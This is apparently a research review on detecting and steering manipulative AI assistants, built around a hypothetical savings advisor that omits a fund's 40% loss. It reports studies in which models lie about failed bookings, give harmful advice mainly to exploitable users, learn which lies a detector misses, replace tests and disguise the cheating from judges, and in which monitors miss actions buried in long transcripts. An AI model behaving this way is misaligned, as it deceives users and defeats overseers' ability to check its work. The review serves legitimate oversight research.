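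A model told only to inform changed minds about as much as one told to persuade, which is uncomfortable for an overseer. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so a modest gap might exist. Conspiracy theories are also an easy case for changing minds with facts, because the evidence is mostly on one side, unlike in a choice between two funds.

More information doesn't always seem to help. Costello and his co-authors also told the model to keep its replies short, which halved their length and did not detectably weaken the effect. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that their AI beat elite debaters who had spent hours practising against it by 4.1 points, and that this lead vanished when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The two results may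 be compatible. The short conversations about conspiracy theories still contained 588 words of AI text and about 18 claims, whereas the restricted AI's 50-word replies over six or seven turns come to little more than 300 words. Perhaps a listener needs a certain amount of evidence, and anything beyond that adds little.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at flattery and accommodation in spoken conversations. People talked with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Under every instruction the model was given, it was sycophantic in at least 87% of conversations, meaning that it validated people and avoided real challenge. Sycophancy had no detectable link to how much opinions moved. People did tend to find the model more persuasive when it was more sycophantic, so their impressions were a poor guide to its influence. The version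 that moved opinion most, by about one point on an 11-point scale, used evidence in 98% of conversations.

This fits the other findings but adds only modest support. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. The 95% interval for the link runs from about −0.5 to +0.4 points, so it does not rule out an effect as large as that of the model's weaker stance. Evidence use also differed between the conditions, but the researchers never varied it by itself.

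### Accurate, inaccurate and incomplete

Rational persuasion is supposed to change minds with facts, so none of this would be worrying if the facts were right. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, an automated checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

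False claims may not be what persuaded people. Science Media Centre Spain notes in its comments on this research that nobody has claimed inaccurate information persuades better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A likely explanation for the overall pattern is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

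In a companion paper published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that supported candidates in the US, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), arguments from facts and evidence persuaded voters more than talk about the candidates' personalities. Models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though all the models were told to be truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

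An overseer could respond by checking facts instead of counting cues. This is feasible, since the automated checker's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It would catch a savings assistant that invented a return, but not step 2, because the 9% is true. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

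Moves that a dialogue-act coder labels "inform" can influence people, so the label doesn't help to identify influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 96.5% of 1,500 conversations contained at least one checkable claim. A monitor that flagged every conversation with such a claim would flag nearly all of them.

To catch the omission, a monitor needs something to compare the claim with. For a fund, that could be the official factsheet, which the monitor would check for facts a customer would want before deciding. This is much harder for a political argument, because people disagree about which facts matter. None of these experiments varied omission by itself, so nobody yet knows how much of the persuasion came from what the models left out.

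### Why count cues at all

Suppose a landlord invents a rival tenant to rush you into signing a lease, but you see through it and walk away. You can still object to the lie, even though you lost nothing. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation the same way. They use the rate of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm and changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, and they argue that overseers should measure both. A low success rate doesn't excuse the attempts. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is narrower because it sets a threshold of significant harm.

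A cue that doesn't change someone's mind can still do harm that these studies didn't measure. Someone who is told that her children will suffer because she is cautious may leave her money where it is but feel dreadful all week.

Counting cues is also more practical, because a company can do it before anyone uses its product, by having one model play the customer. It can't measure serious outcome harm in advance, because an experiment that seriously harmed people would be unethical. Simulated conversations do exaggerate how often cues appear. In Google DeepMind's simulations, 64.5% of the cue-prompted model's replies and 22.3% of the goal-only model's contained cues, more than twice the rates with real people. But the cue-prompted model had the higher rate in both settings, so simulations may be good enough for comparing one version of a model with the next.

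The simulations also included a model that had no hidden goal and only helped the simulated person decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, so giving a model something to sell, without mentioning manipulation, raised the rate more than tenfold. The best reason to count cues may be that they can be a sign that an assistant is working for someone else, even if they do little to change minds.

An auditor who sampled a few hundred of the savings assistant's replies might notice such a rise without being able to tell which customers the assistant had misled. The auditor would need to know the normal rate for honest financial advice, and would need a judge whose ratings people had checked on financial conversations. An assistant that sold the fund only by quoting its 9% return would still pass the audit.

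## How much conversation makes one action

An overseer can judge a single turn, a whole conversation, or thousands of conversations together. An auditor who samples single replies has already chosen the turn as the unit of action. Engineers who want to stop a harmful reply before anyone reads it also tend to favour the turn, and general-purpose screening models such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma usually judge one turn at a time. Researchers who study gradual harm favour the conversation, while companies looking for organised fraud, or for bias in their own product, need many conversations.

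How much text a monitor reads is a separate choice from how much it judges. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes monitors that rate each message after reading everything up to that point. In the savings conversation, such a monitor would already have read that the fund averaged 9% when it rated the offer to move $10,000. But a monitor that rereads the history at every message of a 100-message conversation reads 5,050 messages in total (1 + 2 + … + 100).

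### Ten replies that each pass

Suppose a monitor scores an assistant's replies for pressure. A reply scores one point if a pushy assistant is twice as likely as an honest one to write it, and each additional point doubles that ratio. The monitor flags anything that reaches eight points, a ratio of 256 to 1.

The assistant writes ten replies worth one point each. Each passes easily when judged separately, but together they total ten points, which puts the conversation well over the threshold. Ten points multiply the odds that the assistant is pushy by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one assistant in 1,000 is pushy, one such reply raises the chance that this one is pushy to 0.2%, and all ten raise it to 51%.

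Adding up evidence across replies is only valid if each reply provides new evidence. An honest assistant with a cheerful style may write every reply in the same tone, and ten such replies provide little more evidence about its honesty than one. A monitor that kept adding them up would eventually flag honest assistants for talking longer.

### Detectors tested both ways

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares judging single turns with judging whole conversations. It uses 2,400 conversations, roughly half of which were attempts to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot over several turns. Each detector either read the whole conversation at once or judged every turn alone and flagged the conversation if any turn looked suspicious. The paper's own detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of up to nine small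 classifiers.

| Detector | Attacks missed, by turn | Attacks missed, whole conversation | Harmless flagged, by turn | Harmless flagged, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, all nine classifiers | 18.0% | 15.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 70.9% | 88.6% | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 77.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% | 10.0% |

OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma caught more attacks when they classified each turn separately, but they raised more false alarms, because every turn is another chance to flag an innocent person.

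To allow for this, we can average the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless conversations passed, so that guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's tool then scores 53% both by turn and by conversation. ShieldGemma scores 51% by turn and 53% by conversation, and BAGEL scores 61% and 67%. All three did at least as well when they read the whole conversation, but none of the scores is high. BAGEL can read only 512 tokens, so Hassan and colleagues had to cut many conversations to fit, and it might have gained more with a higher limit.

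None of BAGEL's classifiers was trained on conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 98,626 of them at the security company Zscaler. The detector compresses each turn into a list of numbers. A second network then reads these lists in order and can also look back at the original words. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations.

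When the researchers replaced the second network with a plain average of the turns, the detector caught only 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations. An average loses the order of the turns, so it can't represent a user returning to a topic that the chatbot refused earlier. It is also a simpler model, which may explain some of the drop. Another version kept the second network but couldn't look back at the words. It caught nearly as many attacks as the full detector, 90.8%, but flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations. An overseer who works from compressed records should probably keep the original text too, at least to check whether flagged conversations are harmless.

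Reading more of the conversation did little by itself to improve detection. Llama 3.3 70B, an older general-purpose model, caught 36.2% of attacks when it read only the last four turns. When it examined the whole conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, it caught 37.0%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

Both teams were looking for users who seek harmful content, and Hu and colleagues' detector doesn't use the assistant's last reply. The saver never asks for anything harmful, so detectors like these would have no basis for flagging her conversation, however much of it they processed.

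### Help with manipulating someone else

In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) come closer to the problem of influence. They built 1,000 conversations about relationships, each with five user turns. In half, the user wants help manipulating someone outside the conversation, for example by cutting a partner off from friends or grooming them for money. In the other half, the user may be a victim and wants advice.

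Their monitor, HRGuard, gives each turn a score r. Isolating someone adds 3 points and financial grooming adds 5, while a safe refusal subtracts 4. HRGuard also keeps a running total, c, in which old points fade by 15% a turn:

cₜ = max(0, 0.85cₜ₋₁ + rₜ)

It stops the conversation when a turn scores 5, when the total reaches 6, or when a turn matches one of several severe patterns. It can check the user's requests before the model answers, check the answers, or do both.

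Without a guard, eight language models helped the manipulator in 79% of conversations on average. A general safety instruction reduced this to 53%. Checking the answers reduced it to 10%, but the rate fell below 1% for seven models and stayed at 80% for the other. With both checks, the judging model detected no harmful help in 4,000 conversations. Possible victims still received protective advice in 86% of conversations, about as often as before.

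The second half of that result depends on information that a real monitor wouldn't have. Tan and colleagues gave HRGuard information about which users were victims, and it didn't block their conversations. Without this information, it wrongly blocked 5.2% of victims' conversations with one model and 7.6% with another. The rates of harmful help also depend on which model judges the conversations. Without HRGuard, GPT-4o-mini found harmful help in 41% of all conversations and a Qwen model found it in 9%, though both found much less with HRGuard.

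It's less clear that the running total contributed anything. HRGuard intervened about as often when it used only turn scores as when it used only the total, and its first intervention came around the second turn on average. Five turns are also too few for a slow build-up, since the total would take 15 turns to reach 6 if each turn scored one point.

Tan and colleagues compared HRGuard's check of answers with general-purpose guards on four models. Harmful help remained in 23% to 45% of conversations with the general-purpose guards and in at most 5% with HRGuard. Turn scores alone did about as well, so HRGuard's advantage probably comes from recognizing relationship manipulation.

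### Chat logs of people with delusions

Harm that develops over months is a better test of long units of conversation. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had discovered a new physics. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages.

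Moore and colleagues read logs and wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot implies that it has feelings or consciousness". A Gemini model then labelled each message, using the three before it as context, and applied that code to 21.2% of chatbot messages. The model's agreement with the majority of three human raters (kappa 0.57) was close to the raters' agreement with each other (0.61). But on randomly chosen messages, the raters confirmed only 19 of the 49 labels it applied. Moore and colleagues sensibly recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing which messages people should read.

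One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. The same reply in that character's voice might be harmless in the first week and reinforce the delusion months later. Three earlier messages may not be enough to tell which. The conversations in which people had an assistant script their private messages pose a similar problem, because any one draft looks like ordinary help.

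The researchers also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved might be more likely to send them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to study who was influencing whom. A model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, which 15% of users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' did. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

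effect after t turns = β × 2^(−t/h)

β is the initial strength and h is the half-life, counted in turns taken by whoever is being influenced. Strength is in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life (h) | Average influence across all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | 0.24 |
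| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own messages affected its later ones for much longer. One delusional reply took about eight more chatbot messages to lose nine-tenths of its effect, and new ones often arrived before then, so the effects accumulated. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. To measure this, a test has to continue past the first bad reply.

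The model relies on the order of messages, so something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could have driven both sides of the conversation. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so we don't know whether the same patterns occur among people who talk to a chatbot for just as long without coming to harm. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, so this kind of evidence may be the best available.

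The harm took months, but the model labelled individual messages, and the pattern appeared once the researchers put those labels in order. An overseer can likewise label short units of conversation, then use those labels to judge longer stretches.

Even a whole conversation can be too short to capture one action. One participant had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations. A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation would miss the history this user carried over.

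### Monitors and very long transcripts

Even if longer units reveal more, a capable model can miss dangerous actions when given the entire record. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of programming agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. Adding 800,000 tokens of harmless work before one set of transcripts, in which the agent disabled a firewall, made the monitors miss that action between 2 and 30 times as often.

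Monitors did worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without any prior reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it could reason at length. All three models now have successors, which may do better, but a monitor tested only on short transcripts may still miss actions in long ones.

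Running the monitor repeatedly as the transcript grew helped, because each action was then recent when the monitor processed it. Inserting reminders of what to look for after every tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. In all these experiments, the harmful act was confined to a short stretch of the transcript. Harm spread thinly across the whole transcript could be harder to catch, and Martin and Roger leave that case for future work.

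### Summaries of summaries

Another way to handle a long record is to summarize it in stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic did this after Claude became able to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or working for a click farm, which cheats advertisers by producing fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from one click, but may be able to after seeing several hundred from the same user.

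The system first uses a model to summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, fit into a single request. The model then turns these summaries into a report that describes the overall pattern, rates how harmful it looks and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the pattern looks harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

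The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that nobody listed. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions didn't mention them. Summarising in stages also helped the monitors in the CUAHarm tests.

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At that rate, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 with serious inaccuracies. These errors hardly matter for a click farm, where the same behaviour appears hundreds of times, but they could matter a lot if the evidence is in two or three interactions. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports highly reliable in practice but gave no figure, because inferences about a pattern are harder to check.

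Completeness also depends on what the rater considers important. "The assistant described a fund's returns and moved $10,000 with the customer's agreement" is a fair summary of the savings conversation. A rater thinking about fraud might well call it complete, although it doesn't show that the assistant left out the 40% fall.

### A slant of three in a hundred

Grouping conversations by user works for detecting fraud, where one person does the same thing many times. A biased assistant may have only one conversation with each customer, so an overseer has to group by assistant instead.

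Suppose savers ask an assistant to choose between a growth fund and another fund that suits them equally well. An impartial assistant would recommend each fund half the time, but this one recommends the growth fund 53% of the time. In a single conversation, the slanted assistant is only 1.06 times as likely as an impartial one to recommend the growth fund (0.53/0.50). An overseer who initially thought a slant was 50% likely would think it 51.5% likely after seeing that recommendation once. Reading the conversation more carefully wouldn't help, because the recommendation is reasonable.

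| Conversations | Growth fund, impartial | Growth fund, slanted | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 53 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2,200 | 1,100 | 1,166 | 23 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,300 | 50 | 6.0 |

The standard deviation measures how much the count would typically vary by chance. With 100 conversations, the slant could easily be mistaken for chance variation. With 2,200, a standard statistical test would detect it about four times in five, and with 10,000 it would be unmistakable. If each of those 10,000 savers invested $10,000, the slant would have moved an extra $3 million into the growth fund, even though no one could call any single conversation improper.

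This calculation assumes that the overseer knows the impartial share is 50%, but the growth fund may suit more than half of real customers. The company could compare the assistant's recommendations with those it makes when nobody has told it to favour the fund. Both shares would then vary by chance, so detecting the same gap would take about 4,400 conversations in each group. The coding must also be very accurate, because a program that misread slightly more replies as favouring the growth fund could produce the same three-point gap, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

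Counting across conversations can also strengthen the case that the omission in step 2 of the savings conversation was not an oversight. The assistant might fail to mention the 40% fall once by mistake. But if it quotes the 9% return in 5,000 conversations and mentions the fall in only 40 of them, a mistake is no longer a plausible explanation.

### Delay and privacy

A monitor that judges longer units reaches its verdicts later. If it judges each turn, it can hold back a reply or a transfer, but if it waited for the savings conversation to finish, the money would already have moved. Checking the conversation so far before each tool call is a reasonable compromise, since the monitor could consider steps 1 to 4 when the assistant tried to make the transfer.

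A company with 200 savings conversations a day would need 11 days to collect 2,200, and by then the slant would have steered about 66 savers. That delay may be acceptable when both funds are suitable, but a monthly report could come far too late for someone who is losing touch with reality.

Longer units can also intrude more on users. A summary of one person's conversations over a year may reveal more about them than any one conversation. Anthropic applies the same access restrictions to the summaries as to the original text, and only its safeguards team uses the system. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their labels for diagnosis or automatic enforcement, because a classifier may mistake religious or fictional talk for delusion. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the study's classifier labelled delusional were not, and someone could lose their account because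 of such a mistake.

But a long unit doesn't always require a detailed file on anyone. To find the slant, an overseer only needs to know which fund the assistant recommended in each conversation, without names or text. Mehta and colleagues' statistical model requires only an ordered series of yes-or-no labels. A program still has to read the conversations to produce the labels, and people have to check a sample of its work. An overseer who suspects the assistant rather than its users can start with counts and open individual conversations only if the counts look wrong.

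## Which units can be used to steer an AI

If counts over thousands of conversations show that an assistant favours the growth fund, the company still has to make it stop. The counts don't help much with that, because no single recommendation is improper and so there is no reply to block. By contrast, software can easily block a tool call such as a transfer, but the savings assistant's transfer looks the same as the honest adviser's.

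Each unit offers different ways to change what the AI does. The table applies them to step 3 of the savings conversation, where the assistant asks, "As you're behind on retirement, which growth fund suits you?"

| Unit | Lever | Likely result at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Block the command, as the Claude Code classifier does | None, because step 3 has no tool call |
| Labelled move | Hold the reply back, or penalise the label in training | Fewer questions of every kind, unless someone has written a label for loaded ones |
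| Learned code | Retrain the policy that picks the codes | Different wording, but nobody could say which code carried the assumption |
| Direction in the model's internal activity | Add or subtract it while the model writes | More or fewer questions, or perhaps fewer loaded ones if someone finds a direction for them |
| Effect on the saver | Reward or penalise what savers later believe | Less of any wording that misleads savers, but only after it has misled some |

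Blocking an action doesn't change the assistant, so it may try the same thing in the next conversation. The company can train the assistant not to take that action, but can't be sure what the assistant will do instead.

### Adding a direction while the model writes

In *LATENT-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) steer language models towards a chosen conversational move without retraining them. The models accept speech as well as text, and the five moves are acknowledge, check, explain, query and reply.

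First, a small network takes as input the language model's internal activity, averaged over each turn so far, and predicts which move a person would make next. The language model's weights don't change.

The researchers have already found a direction for each move. For every reply in a set of training conversations, they subtracted the activation at the token before the reply from the activation at the reply's first token. The result is a list of numbers describing what changed as the reply began. They then computed the direction that best separates the changes for one move, such as queries, from those for the other four. The calculation gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within the same kind of move.

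Finally, as the model writes, the system adds the chosen direction to its activity at every token:

h → h + α · c · v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction for the chosen move, c is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. In one test where the researchers supplied the target move, the model made that move 33% of the time without steering, 64% at α = 1 and 55% at α = 2, so too much strength makes steering less effective.

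Across three models and three sets of conversations, steering produced the target move 60.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the best alternative, which wrote several candidate replies and picked one. When the system also had to choose the move, its replies matched the move a person had made 46.9% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the unsteered model and 46.6% for models fine-tuned on human replies. The advantage over fine-tuning is negligible, but steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and lets someone see which move the system chose.

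A language model judged which move each reply made. To check its judgments, three people labelled 500 replies without knowing the intended moves. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.68, and the model matched their majority label on 73.9% of replies. The exact percentages based on the model's labels are therefore uncertain, but the human labels ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

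The system was much better at steering some moves than others. In one model, adding the direction for a query produced a query 99% of the time, while adding the direction for a reply produced a reply only 14% of the time, and often produced an acknowledgement instead. Replies are easy to predict, since people usually answer a yes-or-no question, but when Avsian and colleagues improved the system's predictions of replies, it did not produce them any more often. They no longer steer replies. An overseer could likewise have an excellent detector for a harmful move but no way to influence that move by changing the model's activity.

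The conversations were cooperative tasks, such as one person describing a route while another draws it on a slightly different map. Nobody gained by misleading anyone, so we can't draw conclusions about manipulation from the results. At step 3, the direction for a query wouldn't distinguish the assistant's loaded question from the honest adviser's "If it fell like that again, what would you do?" Subtracting that direction might make the assistant say "You're behind on retirement, so a growth fund suits you." That is arguably worse, although the saver could see the claim and dispute it.

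A separate direction controlled when replies ended, and varied their average length from 71 words to 10. Shortening replies might make an assistant less persuasive, because the AI in the debating experiment lost its lead over human experts when it had to write briefly and slowly. Shorter replies would also leave less room to mention the 40% fall.

### Directions for narrower behaviour

A direction that is useful at step 3 would have to separate loaded questions from plain ones. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made a comparably fine distinction in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They call it sycophantic agreement when a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that knows better agrees, and genuine agreement when the user says 6 and the model agrees. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whether or not the user's answer is right. They computed a direction for each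 behaviour by subtracting the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it.

In one model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers but nearly perpendicular by the middle layers. A dialogue-act coder would label both kinds of reply "agree". Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the rates of the other two behaviours changed by at most 1.0 point.

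These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to steer a model precisely. But the model in the main experiments hardly ever agreed sycophantically to begin with, so the researchers showed that they could make sycophantic agreement more frequent, not that they could remove it from an assistant already prone to it. They also knew the right answer to every sum, whereas someone looking for a "loaded question" direction would need people to decide which questions are loaded, and would have to check that the direction didn't simply track talk about pensions.

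The same independence means that reducing one behaviour may leave related ones unchanged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to training that keeps a model from becoming more likely to agree with users' stances, while keeping it as close as possible to the model ordinary training would have produced. If agreement and praise are separate, an assistant trained this way could stop endorsing the saver's mistakes but keep telling her she is shrewd.

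### A planner that needs no labels

*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, steered whole utterances without labelling them. It also kept the language model frozen, but added a small planner that acts once per utterance. The planner receives the model's activation at the last token of the conversation so far and outputs a vector of 64 numbers. A fixed matrix expands this vector into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation, and the language model writes its next utterance from the combined sequence.

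The researchers first trained the planner and the matrix to reproduce the model's ordinary behaviour. They then ran 10,000 conversations of three rounds each, adding random noise to the vectors, and had another model score the results. Reinforcement learning taught the planner to choose vectors that led to higher scores, including in later rounds. Training for reward commonly makes a model's language unintelligible, but this method avoided that problem because the language model's weights never changed.

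On role-played social tasks such as negotiation, the planner raised a Llama 2 model's score from 3.24 to 3.59, compared with 3.53 for GPT-4. Each score has a standard error of about 0.14, so the lead over GPT-4 is not meaningful and the gain over the unsteered model is only suggestive. The gain was clearer with a stronger conversation partner, where the score rose from 3.25 to 3.73.

A planner learns to maximize whatever its reward measures, so it can also be trained toward harmful goals. If a company rewarded sales, the planner might choose a vector at step 3 that produces the loaded question. An overseer who inspected that vector would find 64 numbers and no obvious way to forbid them. The practical way to control the planner is through its reward, as it is for the learned codes.

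### Why a penalty can move harm

A company can penalise named labels directly, which seems to solve this problem. Suppose it penalises any reply that an automated judge labels "tells the customer she is behind". The assistant could write step 3 as a plain question, in the penalised wording, or in a wording that the label doesn't cover but that sells just as well, such as "Which growth fund would your future self thank you for?"

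Reinforcement learning commonly includes a cost for straying from the original model. With that cost, the best policy gives each reply y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where π₀ is the reply's original probability, R is its reward, and β is the weight on staying close to the original model. The table uses invented starting probabilities, a β of 0.5, a reward of 1 for either wording that sells, and a penalty of 2 for the label.

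| What training rewards or penalises | Plain question | Penalised wording | Unlisted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reward for sales | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| Reward for sales, penalty on the label | 43% | 3% | 54% |
| Penalty on the label only | 85% | 1% | 14% |

When sales are still rewarded, the penalty helps somewhat, cutting the two pushy wordings from 83% of replies to 57%. But an overseer who counted labels would see a fall from 62% to 3% and might think the problem nearly solved, even though more than half of savers would get the unlisted wording. When sales aren't rewarded, the same penalty shifts very little harm to the unlisted wording. How much harm shifts therefore depends heavily on whether something else in training still rewards the harmful behavior.

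### Bookings that failed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed an assistant moving from one harmful tactic to another. They trained a Llama 3 model to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give the assistant bad ratings if it admitted it, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

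The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped learning to lie about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let such questions through because honest travel agents ask them too. Replies that avoided admitting the failure still got higher ratings.

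Filtering helped more in some other tasks, though no version worked best in every task. Mixing ordinary safety training into the data did little to stop harmful advice in a therapy task, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests would have misled a company that relied on them.

Williams and colleagues also found that when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy task would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and give harmful advice mainly to them. Harmful behaviour can therefore shift to different listeners as well as to different wordings. A penalty based on conversations with typical savers could miss an assistant that pressures only anxious savers. The users and their ratings were simulated, so the rates won't carry over to real customers, but the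 incentive is realistic.

### Gaps that a model can learn

Better detectors reduce the problem, though not quite as simple arithmetic would suggest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models on questions such as whether an app had recently had any problems, when the instructions mentioned one. A lie earned 2 points if a detector missed it and lost 1 if the detector caught it, while the truth earned 1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns

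2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is less than the truth earns once p exceeds one-third. A model that lied without knowing which lies would pass should therefore become honest with quite a poor detector.

Models trained with a method that scores their own attempts lied in over 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They must have learned which lies the detector missed. The detector relied partly on phrasing, and when the researchers let the model drift further from the original, nearly every answer followed one odd template that began by announcing caution. The models were mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies or when training kept them closer to the original model. Another method, which learns from a fixed set of paired answers instead of the model's own attempts, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave counted only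 answers that contradicted the instructions as deceptive, so they probably would not have counted the loaded question at step 3, and their detector probably would have missed it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the role of learnable gaps more directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their small model, Qwen3-4B, could get credit for a programming problem by replacing the tests meant to check its answer. When they used a language model as judge to penalise this, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, and the cheating became better disguised. The share of cheating answers that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%, and the share with blocks of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

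The researchers compared real monitors with artificial ones that had the correct answers but randomly gave some wrong ones. An artificial monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy was 70% or higher before training. Random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to exploit. A list of named cues is at the other extreme, because it misses the same unlisted tactics every time.

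Replacing the judge after training may not reveal the problem. In runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The disguises that worked on one language model mostly worked on the others.

### When a penalty works

The same research includes a good counterexample that is closer to the savings conversation. Wong and colleagues trained the model to answer patients who suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient, so it learned to flatter patients. The researchers first tried to penalise this using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activity, but it did not work. They then lowered the threshold for raising a flag, included easier questions, and dropped flagged answers from training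 instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Using a stronger language model as the judge, with a penalty, worked equally well.

Here the correct answer was rewarded twice as much as flattery, so the model had a better alternative. That can't be the whole explanation, because a strong judge also stopped another version of the model from inventing facts in biographies, even though invention brought more reward. Dropping flagged answers had a further advantage with probes. In the programming task, penalties taught the model to shift its internal activity so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Dropping the answers prevented this shift, though the model could still exploit gaps the probe already had. It is unknown whether any of this holds for much larger models.

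Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success with probes. They trained a Gemma model to correct or withdraw its own false claims, using probes on a frozen copy of the original model to provide the reward. Hallucinations, or invented claims, fell by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer mistakes, and the rest came from a system that flagged doubtful claims and inserted corrections as the model wrote. Saying less can explain only a small part of the gain, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer by itself and 59.1 with corrections inserted, compared with 63.6 for the original. The probes also remained accurate on the trained model.

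If a probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can't fool it by rearranging its own activity. It can still find wording that fools the probe, as the lying models did even though their detector also read the original model. Prasad and colleagues' results may differ because nothing in their training rewarded the model for inventing claims. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* likewise reports that rewarding a model based on a monitor of its written reasoning can improve its behavior if the training pressure is light.

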